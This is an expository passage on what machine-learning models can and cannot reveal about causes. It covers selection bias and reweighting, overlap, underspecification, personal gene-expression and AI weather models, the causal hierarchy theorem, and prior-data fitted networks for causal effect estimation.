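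The proof relies on two hypothetical worlds that produce identical data. In the first, 500 of 1,000 reactions succeed, and chemists publish 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, so the journals contain 450 successes and 50 failures. In the second, 900 of 1,000 reactions succeed, and chemists publish half of their results regardless of outcome, which gives the same 450 successes and 50 failures. A model trained on either set of journals will predict a 90% success rate, which is correct in the second world but far above the true 50% in the first. Collecting more published results or examining the model more closely cannot reveal which world the data came from.

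Outside information can break the tie. Suppose there are other variables C, and Y is independent of E once X and C are fixed. If researchers have measured C together with X in the whole population, then

P(Y | X) = Σ_c P(Y | X, C = c, E = 1) × P(C = c | X).

The first factor comes from the selected data and the second from a source such as a census. The formula resembles the back-door adjustment, but its weights come from a different dataset.

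Estimating a causal effect also requires dealing with confounding. Bareinboim and Tian showed that, when there are no hidden common causes, the effect of X on Y can be recovered from selected data alone, provided that entry into the data is not influenced by Y or by any cause that affects Y by a route other than through X. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) gives conditions for estimating effects when confounding and selection occur together. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) gives a graphical test for whether results from a selected group of experimental subjects need outside data.

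### Reweighting

The most common correction for selection effects is inverse-probability weighting, which weights each case by one divided by its chance of entering the data. Suppose a population of 10,000 people is half graduates, and 4% of graduates and 12% of the others are in poor health, or 8% overall. If 10% of graduates and 2% of the others volunteer, the data will contain 500 graduates, 20 of them in poor health, and 100 others, 12 of them in poor health. The rate among volunteers is 32 out of 600, or 5.3%. Counting each graduate ten times and everyone else fifty times gives 800 out of 10,000, the correct 8%.

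Weighting can correct for selection only if volunteering does not depend on health among people with the same education, and every kind of person has some chance of entering the data. The strict version of the compound example fails the second condition because weak, hard-to-make compounds never appear, so no weighting can account for them.

Weighting also reduces precision, because a few people represent many. After weighting, the 600 volunteers above provide about as much information as a random sample of 333.

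For UK Biobank, van Alten and colleagues estimated each participant's chance of taking part from variables that the census also recorded, such as age, education, region and home ownership. Weights based on these estimates removed 87% of the bias on average but reduced the effective sample to 32% of its original size. Because they tested the method on census variables that also went into the weights, they recomputed the weights for each association without its two variables, and this still removed about 69% of the bias. They warn against adding the variables that predict participation to a regression as controls instead, because those variables can be colliders.

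Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2025) then applied their weights to genetics in *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes*, re-estimating how strongly common genetic variants relate to ten traits. For variants that other studies had already linked to a trait, the estimated effects grew by 11% for years of education and 18% for weekly alcoholic drinks, but by only 2% for height, which has little to do with volunteering. For breast cancer they shrank by 16%. The number of variants that passed the significance threshold for body-mass index fell from 1,205 to 127. Some of the lost variants may have been false positives, but the weighted estimates are also noisier.

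The effect of correcting for participation bias depends on the reference population. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (2023) used the Health Survey for England, which is much smaller than the UK Biobank and had a participation rate of only 68%. That correction mostly reduced the genetic effects. A biobank linked to a health system has a better reference population, because the system also holds records of patients who did not join. *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* (2026) reports that, for a biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles, these records distinguished participants from other patients with an AUC of 0.85. Weighting by the predicted chance of joining reproduced 54% more of the known genetic associations than the unweighted analysis.

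### Collecting the missing cases

When reweighting cannot work, someone has to run the missing experiments. Jia and colleagues recommend listing all the options, ruling out those that are impossible or impractical, and sampling at random from the rest. To test this, they compared a model trained on random reactions with one trained on human choices, running 100 further reactions that only one of the models predicted would succeed. For six amines, only the model trained on random reactions had predicted successes that the other had not, and each of these amines gave at least one success. For two other amines, both models had made such predictions, and the model trained on human choices did slightly better, with 16 successes out of 20 against 12.

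Beker and colleagues want robots to repeat reactions under many conditions, since chemists have little reason to repeat a successful reaction under worse ones. Some companies already run similar experiments. *Extracting Mechanistic Information from an Open Data Set* (2026) reanalyses a set of Suzuki reactions in which Pfizer systematically varied the solvent, the base and other ingredients. Conversion ranged from 0% to 100%. Yield-BERT, one of the models that Beker and colleagues tested, had an average error of 8.1 points on a systematic set of 5,760 Suzuki reactions and 14 points after retraining on the published literature. Part of that gap is due to the greater variety of the published reactions, so it can't be used on its own to measure the benefit of including failures.

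### Traces of selection inside a model

Uneven sampling can strongly affect how a model represents its data. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin et al., 2026) studied models whose training data contained 119 clusters of similar proteins from cellular organisms for every one from viruses. A model represents each protein as a list of numbers. In one model, a single direction in these lists accounted for 73% of the variation between proteins. A protein's position along this direction correlated almost perfectly with how badly the model filled in hidden parts of its sequence. Cellular proteins were at one end, shuffled and random sequences at the other, and viral proteins in between.

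The reason for the viruses' position is harder to determine. Viral proteins are rare in the training data, but they also evolve under different pressures, and Bigot and colleagues think both matter. They tested cellular proteins released after the model's training. These had a median error score of 5.3, against 3.2 for older cellular proteins and 15.3 for viral ones, so being new to the model explains little of the gap. The same direction appeared in a model whose developers had excluded viral sequences altogether. An observer who finds it therefore cannot tell whether biologists sampled a group thinly or someone left it out.

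Selection sometimes produces an association that cannot be real. In UK Biobank and the customer data of the genetics company 23andMe, a person's sex appears to be partly heritable through chromosomes other than X and Y. No known biological mechanism could cause this, and the pattern is absent from datasets that enrol people more passively. Van Alten and colleagues give the likely explanation, which is that the influences on taking part differ between men and women. A geneticist who found this pattern in a model would know that something was wrong with the sample.

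Selection can also hide a real relationship. When Jia and colleagues removed data on six properties of the amines, such as whether the molecule contains rings, the model trained on random reactions became less accurate, but the one trained on human choices did not. The students' choices had obscured the role of these properties. Someone who inspected only the second model would see that the six inputs contribute little, but could not tell whether they are irrelevant or the students had never varied the conditions enough to reveal their effect.

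The reports in the compound example don't reveal the selection effect either. Suppose the filter is leaky and lets through a few compounds that are neither potent nor easy to make. A logistic regression predicting potency from these reports would give difficulty of synthesis a weight of about 2.2, the same as if nine in ten hard-to-make compounds really were potent. Such a trade-off is chemically plausible, so a chemist would have no reason to doubt the weight. Finding the error would take the laboratory's notebooks, which list twice as many hard-to-make compounds as the reports do.

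## Domain of validity

An association can be free of confounding and selection effects and still fail in a new setting. A finding's domain of validity is the set of populations, input values and interventions for which it holds. To make that exact, let f(x) be a model's prediction of how likely an outcome Y is for a case with input x. The finding is valid at a given point if

|f(x) − P_e(Y | X = x; σ)| ≤ ε.

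Here P_e is the distribution in population e, σ is the intervention in force (possibly none), and ε is the largest error the user can accept. The domain of validity is the set of combinations of e, x and σ that meet this condition.

The earlier examples include a failure on each axis. The chest X-ray network lost accuracy on a new population, patients in Indiana. A model trained on the chemistry students' reactions had little training data at pH values far from 8. The low predicted risk for asthma patients did not hold under do(C = home).

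Interventions that set a variable to the same value can have different effects. A patient can lose ten kilograms through diet, surgery or untreated cancer, and her prognosis depends on which. An effect of weight loss estimated from dieters holds, at best, for interventions that resemble dieting.

### Overlap

Suppose that in the severity example doctors treat every severe patient instead of 80% of them. In the records, 50% of severe patients still recover with treatment, and 90% of mild patients recover with it and 80% without, but there are no untreated severe patients. Treating everyone still gives a recovery rate of 70%. Treating no one gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × u, where u is the recovery rate of untreated severe patients. Since u could be anything from 0 to 1, this rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and treatment might raise recovery by as much as 30 percentage points or lower it by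 as much as 20.

Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, or positivity. For a treatment T and adjustment variable S, it requires

0 < P(T = 1 | S = s) < 1

for every value s that occurs in the population. More patients from the same hospitals would pin down the three known rates and do nothing for the fourth.

A trained model will give a number for u anyway. If it assumes that severity lowers recovery by the same amount with and without treatment, it will predict 40%. A more flexible model might predict 10%. Both fit the records equally well, and a held-out test set cannot show which prediction is more accurate, because it contains no untreated severe patients either. The number comes from the model's inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to fit some patterns over others.

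Overlap gets harder to satisfy as the number of inputs grows. If each of the 46 features in the pneumonia records took only two values, there would be about 70 trillion possible patients, but the model was trained on only 9,847. Nearly every prediction therefore depends on the assumption that similar patients have similar outcomes, which is often reasonable.

### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. They trace underspecification to a lack of positivity.

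The simplest case D'Amour and colleagues consider is a standard epidemic model, in which infected people transmit a disease at rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues changed only the starting value of D in their fitting procedure, the forecast peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

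Large networks behave similarly. The team trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed. On the standard test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images. The team also built 1,000 genetic risk scores for eye pressure by choosing different representatives from groups of variants that people tend to inherit together. The scores did about equally well on British participants in UK Biobank. On other participants, their accuracy varied far more and correlated only weakly (0.135) with their accuracy on the British participants.

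Underspecification differs from the confounding described earlier, because a strong confounder pushes every copy of a model towards the same shortcut, whereas an underspecified procedure produces copies that disagree. Retraining with new seeds is therefore an easy check on knowledge read from a model, since a pattern that appears in one copy and not the next probably reflects the seed. Agreement between copies does not show that the data determined the pattern, because copies of the same architecture share an inductive bias and can agree on an answer that the data never constrained.

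### One reference genome, many people

Sequence-to-expression models use the DNA around a gene to predict its expression, the amount of RNA that cells make from it. Developers trained the early models on the reference genome, a single standard human sequence, which has thousands of genes but only one version of each. The models' predictions of how a gene's expression differs between people were therefore extrapolations.

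In *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023) used four models to predict the expression of 3,259 genes from the personal DNA of 421 people. Across genes within one person, predicted and measured expression correlated at 0.55 on average for Enformer, the best of the four. Across people at a single gene, the correlations centred on zero for all four models. For some genes the correlations were strongly positive or strongly negative, and the models often disagreed about the direction.

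Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA*, tested Enformer on 6,825 genes in brain tissue from 839 people. For the gene DDX11, its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with measured expression and rested on the same variant that a separate statistical analysis had identified as causal. But the correlation was significant for only 598 genes, and it was negative for 195 of these. Enformer could often find a variant that mattered but got the direction of its effect wrong. A much simpler network that the team trained in the same way had the same problem. One explanation they offer is that the mechanisms that make one gene more active than another differ from those that make a gene's activity vary between people.

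AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, predicts personal gene expression better than Enformer. *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* (Shen, 2025) compared the two models on 300 genes across many tissues. AlphaGenome's predictions correlated positively with measured expression in 72% of the gene–tissue pairs, against 45% for Enformer, but it still did worse than simple models trained directly on individuals. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) compares its predictions with 17,675 estimated effects of single-letter variants that earlier analyses had marked as probably causal. The correlation was 0.50 when the sign counted and 0.10 for the sizes alone, so most of the agreement comes from predicting the direction correctly.

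Training on many people's genomes helps only in part. Spiro, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes*, found that it improved predictions for new people, mainly because the model picked out predictive variants and not because it learned rules that carry over to other genes. *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* reports that retraining Enformer on about 300 genes improved predictions for unseen people but not for unseen genes. *Assessing large-scale genomic language models in predicting personal gene expression* finds the same pattern in newer models, including AlphaGenome and Evo2. In *BEND 2.0* (2026), simple linear models learned from the DNA of several hundred people. Using each person's own DNA instead of someone else's raised the correlation by up to 0.062 at genes seen in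 training but gave no clear benefit in new gene regions.

He, Palamuttam and Danko (2025) provide some evidence on the other side. In *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction*, they report better predictions of the effects of individual variants, and the improvement persisted after further training on new cell types and new kinds of measurement. They studied molecular marks of gene regulation as well as expression, and models have generally predicted effects close to a variant better than its effect on expression.

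PrediXcan, the best simple competitor to Enformer, shows that a model can predict gene expression across people without identifying the variants that cause it to differ. It fits a separate linear model to each gene, using the variants near it. On the 1,570 genes where Sasse and colleagues could compare the two, PrediXcan predicted 921 significantly and Enformer 162, and PrediXcan never got the direction wrong. But people inherit neighbouring variants together, so PrediXcan can put its weight on a harmless neighbour of the causal variant. That is good enough for predicting expression in another person from a similar population, but it would mislead a biologist who edited the neighbour in a dish and expected expression to change. PrediXcan also has no prediction for a variant absent from its training data. Enformer can take any sequence, including edited ones, and predicts the effect of the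 edit itself, though its predictions were often wrong.

### Storms outside the archive

AI weather models offer a cleaner test because researchers can use physics to answer questions that archived weather data cannot. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather that combines past observations with a physical model. They learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, without being given the equations of motion.

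*Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) applies classic experiments from atmospheric theory to one such model, Pangu-Weather. Each experiment added a single disturbance to an average winter or summer atmosphere, a smooth state that never occurs on a real day. Steady heating in the tropics produced the pattern of winds and waves that theory predicts. After a change to the pressure field alone, the winds adjusted until the two balanced. A weak low-pressure system in the subtropics grew into a hurricane if it was deep enough at the start, but did not grow without moisture in the air. Although the model was trained only on passive records, it responded to these interventions roughly as the atmosphere would.

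Such models have struggled with intensity. In 2025 Qiang Sun and colleagues retrained the weather model FourCastNet without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above and tested it on Category 5 storms. Its global forecasts were about as accurate as those of a version trained on all the data, but it could not forecast the strongest storms, predicting them to be too weak. When they removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, evidently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. So it could apply what it had learned to a new place more easily than to a new intensity. Sun's group later argued that the same kind of transfer helped a model forecast the 2024 rain in Dubai, which was unprecedented for the region but not for the world.

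AI weather models have difficulty with storms that move in rare ways, as well as with storms of rare strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall from 2020 to 2024, but did poorly on the few storms that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

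Results from 2026 are mixed. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that physics-based forecasts still beat AI models on record-breaking extremes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) is more favourable to AI. It tested three newer models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two that were tested in their operational versions improved on the European forecasting centre's physics-based ensemble, and by a larger margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. But even after further training on the centre's own analyses, their storm intensities stayed close to those in ERA5, whose coarse grid understates the peak winds of strong cyclones. Accuracy near ordinary cyclones does not guarantee accuracy for a storm outside the range of the archive.

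Researchers have begun to use the models to study such storms. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, found small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, that would send it towards the American coast as Sandy went in 2012. The simulated storm had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. Planners would like to know whether such a storm could happen. The model's record on real weather is good evidence that a storm could take this path, since Sandy took a similar one, but weaker evidence that its pressure could fall so low.

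### Does wide validity require causal knowledge?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of the claim that a model must have captured causes if it keeps working when the world changes. The agent in the proof sees some of the variables in its environment and makes one decision, such as a prediction, that does not alter the environment. It faces a large set of shifts, which are interventions on each variable and random mixtures of them, and it knows which shift has occurred. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. If the regret is zero for every shift, then in almost all environments an observer can use the agent's choices alone to work out the whole causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff.

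Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly predicting whether a patient will have a fever. An observer wants to know whether a drug affects fever, but can ask the agent only what it would predict under various interventions.

1. Nobody gets the drug, and the agent calls "fever".
2. Doctors also cool a randomly chosen share q of the patients, which always removes the fever. The agent switches to "no fever" once q passes 37.5%. An optimal agent switches when the chance of fever is one half, so (1 − 0.375) × p = 0.5, and p, the fever rate without the drug, is 80%.
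3. Everybody gets the drug, and the agent calls "no fever". This time doctors warm a random share of patients, which always produces one. The agent switches at about 28.6%, so 0.286 + 0.714 × p = 0.5, and the fever rate with the drug is 30%.

The drug therefore lowers the rate of fever from 80% to 30%, and the observer has learned this without treating anyone.

Richens and Everitt extend the proof to imperfect agents. If the regret is small, the observer recovers an approximate causal model, but its errors grow in proportion to the regret and it may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

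The theorem does not show that training on observational data will produce such an agent. In fact, it implies that no training method can reliably adapt to a causal structure that the training data cannot determine. An observer also needs reason to believe that the agent's answers are nearly optimal under interventions that nobody has carried out, and a good score on past data does not provide one. The proof does not cover the pneumonia project's decision, because sending a patient home changes the outcome, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

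Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether a model that uses only the causes of an outcome transfers better to a new population, as it should if causal relationships stay stable while other associations drift. They trained about 42,000 models on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education and politics, each with a natural change of population, and used published research to classify the inputs. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking as causes, obesity as arguably a cause, and high blood pressure as an effect. In all 16 tasks, the models with every input did best in both the original and the new population, up to the margin of error. Adding effects of the outcome to its causes improved accuracy in the new population in all five tasks where they could try it. Methods designed to find relationships that are stable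 across environments did no better than ordinary models given the arguably causal inputs.

The theory behind the hope is a worst-case guarantee. A predictor that uses all the direct causes of an outcome has the smallest maximum error when interventions on the inputs can be arbitrarily large, and when the change leaves the mechanism that produces the outcome alone. It does not follow that the predictor wins when the change is mild. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, make the point with a simulation. In a version with one input of each kind,

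y = x + s × r + noise,

where x is the cause, r is a non-causal input, and s is the strength of the association with r, equal to 1 in training. Let x, r and the noise be independent with variance 1. A model with both inputs learns y = x + r, and its average squared error in a new population is 1 + (1 − s)². A model that uses only x has an error of 1 + s². If the association weakens to s = 0.8, the errors are 1.04 and 1.64. If it reverses to s = −1, they are 5 and 2. Dropping r pays only when s falls below one half, that is, when the association loses more than half its strength.

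In the tasks where the gap was largest, Machlanski and colleagues found that many non-causal inputs kept nearly the same relation to the outcome across populations, while some "causal" inputs, such as race and place of birth in the income task, did not. That suggests hidden confounding or wrong causal labels. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) also attribute the gap to hidden confounders, whose distribution changes between populations. Extra inputs can then help by carrying information about the hidden variable. Nastl and Hardt add that causal effects themselves vary. For example, smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California.

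These results are consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which requires success under every local intervention, including extreme ones, whereas the 16 tasks involve moves between states, hospitals or groups of people. Their agent also knows what has changed and can use every input. It can diagnose a disease from its symptoms, which are effects, and stop relying on a symptom that a new drug suppresses. A model confined to causes cannot use symptoms at all. So a model can generalise well across ordinary populations without any causal knowledge worth extracting, and good transfer is evidence of such knowledge only to the extent that the shifts were large and varied. Nastl and Hardt name predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a task where causal methods might still prove useful. The shift there is severe because the patients lose the care that kept them alive.

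## Why observational data alone do not settle what causes what

Even complete knowledge of how variables are associated in one population does not settle which of them cause which. Take two variables, X and Y, that are each either 0 or 1. In a very large set of records, each equals 1 half the time, and the two agree in 90% of cases. At least three different worlds would produce exactly these records:

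- In the forward world, a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X with a random error 10% of the time.
- In the reverse world, a fair coin sets Y, and X copies Y with the same error rate.
- In the hidden-coin world, neither variable affects the other. X always copies a fair coin that nobody records, and Y copies the same coin with errors 10% of the time.

In each world, X and Y are both 1 in 45% of cases, both 0 in another 45%, only X is 1 in 5%, and only Y is 1 in 5%. The worlds differ only in what happens when someone sets a variable from outside.

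| World | Y = 1 among cases with X = 1 | Y = 1 after do(X = 1) | X = 1 after do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reverse | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hidden coin | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the forward world, Y still copies X after do(X = 1), so Y equals 1 with probability 0.9. In the other two worlds, X has no effect on Y, so the probability that Y equals 1 stays at 0.5.

The records do narrow the possibilities a little. In half of all cases X is already 1, so setting it to 1 changes nothing, and these cases contribute 0.45 to the probability that Y = 1. In the other half, nobody has seen what Y would be if X were 1, so they could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) therefore lies between 0.45 and 0.95. By the same reasoning, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) lies between 0.05 and 0.55, so switching X from 0 to 1 could raise the probability that Y = 1 by as much as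 0.9 or lower it by as much as 0.1. Statisticians call this partial identification. More records would give more precise estimates of these limits but would not bring the limits closer together.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues' version of Pearl's rule, concerns three levels of questions (association, intervention and counterfactuals, from lowest to highest). For a given true model, a level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that gives the same answers at the lower level also gives the same answers at the higher one. Under the theorem, almost no structural causal model has such a collapse.

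"Almost" here means that the models with a collapse form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them. These exceptions all concern the step from interventions to counterfactuals. There are none for the step from association to intervention, because for every model there is another model that matches all its observations but differs on some intervention.

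When the variables depend on each other, Bareinboim and colleagues build a rival model in which one hidden variable drives all of them, as in the hidden-coin world. Even a correlation of zero doesn't establish that one variable has no effect on another. Suppose half of all patients take a drug, and half of each group recovers while the rest die. These records would arise if the drug did nothing, but also if it would have saved every untreated patient who died and made no difference to anyone else. In the second case, the drug's benefit doesn't appear in the records because the patients it would help don't take it. They are a quarter of all patients, so treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

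The theorem guarantees that observational data alone leave at least one causal question unanswered, but not that they leave all of them unanswered. Bareinboim and colleagues also warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, since much of their field consists of finding assumptions that rule out rival causal models.

A large enough neural network can approximate practically any function, but this does not guarantee that it will find the true mechanisms from the records. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes what a network can represent from what it can learn. It defines a neural causal model, in which a separate network computes each variable from its causes and some random numbers. Two networks that share a random number represent two variables with a hidden common cause.

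Xia and colleagues proved that for every structural causal model whose variables take finitely many values, some neural causal model matches it at all three levels. They also proved that the hierarchy theorem still applies to neural causal models. One neural causal model could reproduce the forward world, another the reverse world and a third the hidden-coin world, and all three would fit the records perfectly. Training would produce one of them, but its fit would be no reason to prefer it to the other two.

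Their remedy is to supply a causal graph. Their algorithm uses the graph and observational data to determine whether the effect is identifiable, meaning that the two together fix its value. If it is, the algorithm estimates it. For the coin records, a graph containing only X → Y gives 0.9. If the graph also allows a hidden common cause of X and Y, the effect is not identifiable.

### What the internals can add

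Someone might hope that a network trained in the forward world would look different inside from one trained in the reverse world, even if their predictions were the same. For purely observational training, the following argument excludes this:

1. Training uses only samples from the joint distribution of the recorded variables.
2. Worlds that share this distribution therefore give every possible set of trained weights the same probability.
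3. Whatever anyone reads from the internals is a function of the weights.
4. So no reading can separate such worlds better than the odds that the reader started with.

In symbols, let g be the reading. Bayes' rule gives

P(forward | g) / P(reverse | g) = [P(forward) / P(reverse)] × [P(g | forward) / P(g | reverse)].

The last ratio equals 1 by steps 1 to 3, so a biologist who thought the forward world was three times as likely as the reverse one before examining the network should still think so afterwards.

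The claim that training uses only observational samples is the one most likely to be false in practice. Records that look observational may contain natural experiments, and text may include what people have learned from deliberate experiments. Developers can also introduce experimental information when they choose among finished models. If they keep the model that best matches laboratory results, its weights depend on those results, even though the training data contained none of them.

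Rival causal explanations that imply exactly the same distribution must assign the data equal probabilities. Two training runs on the same records usually end with different weights, but the differences come from the random seed and carry no information about the world. It is uncertain whether the rivals that matter in a real case share a distribution. For some kinds of variable, cause and effect leave different traces in the data, and reversing the causal direction would require a strange mechanism. The hierarchy theorem still guarantees some rival with the same distribution, but that rival may be contrived, and dismissing it requires an assumption about which mechanisms are plausible.

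Any reading is a function of the weights, including the network's activations on any input, the features found in them, and its response when someone edits an input or an activation. Checking the training records as well would not help, because they too are equally probable in each world. A reader may also bring outside knowledge, as the doctors did when they explained the asthma rule by intensive care. That knowledge can be decisive, but it belongs in the starting odds.

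Reading a model's internals can still be useful despite these limits. A network may reveal one association among millions that nobody had thought to look for, and background knowledge may then rule out some causal explanations. For example, if the association is between an inherited gene variant and a disease, the disease cannot have caused the variant, but a common cause such as ancestry remains possible.

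The argument therefore leaves three ways out: asymmetries in the data, data that are not purely observational, and assumptions made in advance.

### Assumptions built into the training

Some assumptions come from the design of the model. A logistic regression trained on the coin records to predict Y from X has a weight of about 4.4 on X, whichever world produced the records. One trained to predict X from Y has the same weight on Y. The direction of prediction reflects only the developer's choice of input, so it is not evidence that X causes Y.

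Researchers often describe neural networks as having a simplicity bias, a tendency to fit simple patterns before complicated ones during training. This bias doesn't help to choose between the forward and reverse worlds, which are equally simple because each needs one fair coin and one error rate. The simplest model that fits may also not be the true one. A preference for simplicity would rank the hidden-coin world last because it needs an extra variable, yet unrecorded causes are common in data such as hospital records. What is simple for a network to compute may also have little to do with how the world produces the data.

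A bias that happens to match the world will yield a correct causal reading, possibly in every retrained copy. Trusting that reading requires a reason to expect the match, and the training data do not provide one.

### Networks trained on simulated worlds

Some researchers deliberately build in causal assumptions, using prior-data fitted networks. Such a network trains on a very large number of artificial datasets, generated by a simulator called the "prior". Researchers can then give it a whole new dataset and get answers to questions about it without further training. One such network, TabPFN, makes ordinary predictions from tables, and in 2025 several groups adapted the method to estimate causal effects.

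*Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on simulated interventions. A simulator draws a random structural causal model, generates observational records from it, then intervenes on the treatment in the same model and records the outcomes. The network receives only the observational records and is trained to predict the outcomes of the intervention. After training on millions of such models, it can estimate effects in a new dataset without the causal graph. In tests on simulated data, it did about as well as methods that had the correct graph.

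In the coin example, the network's answer depends on how often the simulator draws each world. Suppose the simulator draws the forward, reverse and hidden-coin worlds equally often, and the network receives a million records in which X and Y agree 90% of the time. The network's best estimate of P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the average, (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.63, which is wrong in all three worlds. If the simulator drew the forward world 80% of the time and split the rest equally between the others, the best estimate would be 0.82. Neither estimate would change if the network received a billion records instead.

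Robertson and colleagues prove that training brings the network as close as possible to the true results of interventions, on average over the simulator's worlds, but they add that this does not make every effect estimable in the traditional sense. In a test with a hidden confounder, where no method can determine the effect, the network's predictions were suitably spread out. The researchers also say that the network's performance on real data depends critically on how well the simulator captures real causal complexity.

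*CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) uses a different simulator. It takes a table, real or artificial, and picks some columns as patient characteristics and two others as the outcomes with and without treatment. It then assigns treatment at random, with a probability that depends only on the chosen characteristics. Every simulated world is therefore free of hidden confounding and has both treated and untreated cases of every kind. Given the coin records, with X as the treatment, a network trained on these worlds should output 0.9, because the simulator can produce only the forward world of the three.

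Balazadeh and colleagues prove that estimates of this kind converge to the truth as data accumulate if and only if the effect is identifiable throughout the simulator's worlds. In the proof, they group worlds that share an observational distribution. More data eventually identify the right group but cannot distinguish the worlds within it, so the estimate converges only if the effect is the same in all of them.

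Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, criticise Do-PFN on this ground. They prove that if a simulator gives any weight to worlds that violate the identifying assumptions, the resulting estimates cannot in general converge unless the errors happen to cancel out. Their own system, CausalFM, has separate simulators for different situations, such as when all confounders are recorded or when there is an instrumental variable, and the user has to know which situation applies.

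But convergence is an advantage only if the excluded worlds are impossible. For someone with no outside reason to exclude a hidden coin, a wide range that never narrows summarizes the coin records more accurately than a confident 0.9. Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can use the data to test the assumption of no hidden confounding, and that their method has no guarantee without it. Ma and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis when users doubt the assumptions.

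Good benchmark scores do not remove this limit. CausalPFN had the best average rank across 310 datasets for estimating how effects differ between individuals, but those datasets were built so that the recorded variables account for all confounding. The scores therefore measure how well the network estimates effects when its main assumption holds. When Balazadeh and colleagues tested networks on kinds of mathematical functions absent from their training, the networks were severely overconfident. Widening the networks' uncertainty ranges to fit the observed outcomes corrected this, but it could not detect a hidden common cause, because the forward and hidden-coin worlds have identical observed outcomes.

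The simulator can also lead to wrong estimates when the records include all the confounders. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) reports that prior-data fitted networks can implicitly shrink the confounding visible in the data towards zero, which biases the estimated effect.

In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) compared the three networks on 40 simulated worlds. For each world, they kept the true effect fixed and varied which extra information the network received: the confounder, the intermediate step through which the treatment works, an instrumental variable, or noisy stand-ins for the confounder. None of the three networks was best in every case. When they removed the confounder without replacing it, most methods made much larger errors.

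They also changed the worlds themselves. Reversing the direction of the confounder's influence did not change the treatment's true effect, but it did change CausalPFN's estimates. Doubling the true effect should have doubled the estimates, but Do-PFN's estimates tracked the change poorly. In three of the four settings, TabPFN combined with an explicit formula for the situation, such as back-door adjustment, had the lowest error. CausalFM was best with an instrumental variable. So stating causal assumptions in a formula need not reduce accuracy, and it makes them easier to dispute than assumptions inside a simulator.

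Robertson and colleagues suggest that Do-PFN may first work out a causal structure and then adjust for the right variables, and that studying its internals could confirm this. Such a study would reveal a method of causal inference, which might be valuable in itself. The method's accuracy for a real hospital would still depend on how closely the hospital resembles the simulated worlds Do-PFN was trained on.

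### The coloured digits

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, put a number on how wrong an observational learner must sometimes be. Let R(P, P′) be the share of a chosen set of interventions on which two candidate worlds, P and P′, give different results. For any learner that sees only observational data,

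worst-case expected error ≥ ½ × the largest R(P, P′) among candidates that fit the data.

If two candidate causal models disagree on 30% of the interventions, any set of predictions must be wrong on at least 15% of them if one of the two models is true. More observational data cannot reduce this minimum when the models differ only in situations that never occur without an intervention. The bound holds even for a learner that knows which variables directly affect which, because it still lacks data on how the mechanisms behave for combinations of inputs that never arise on their own.

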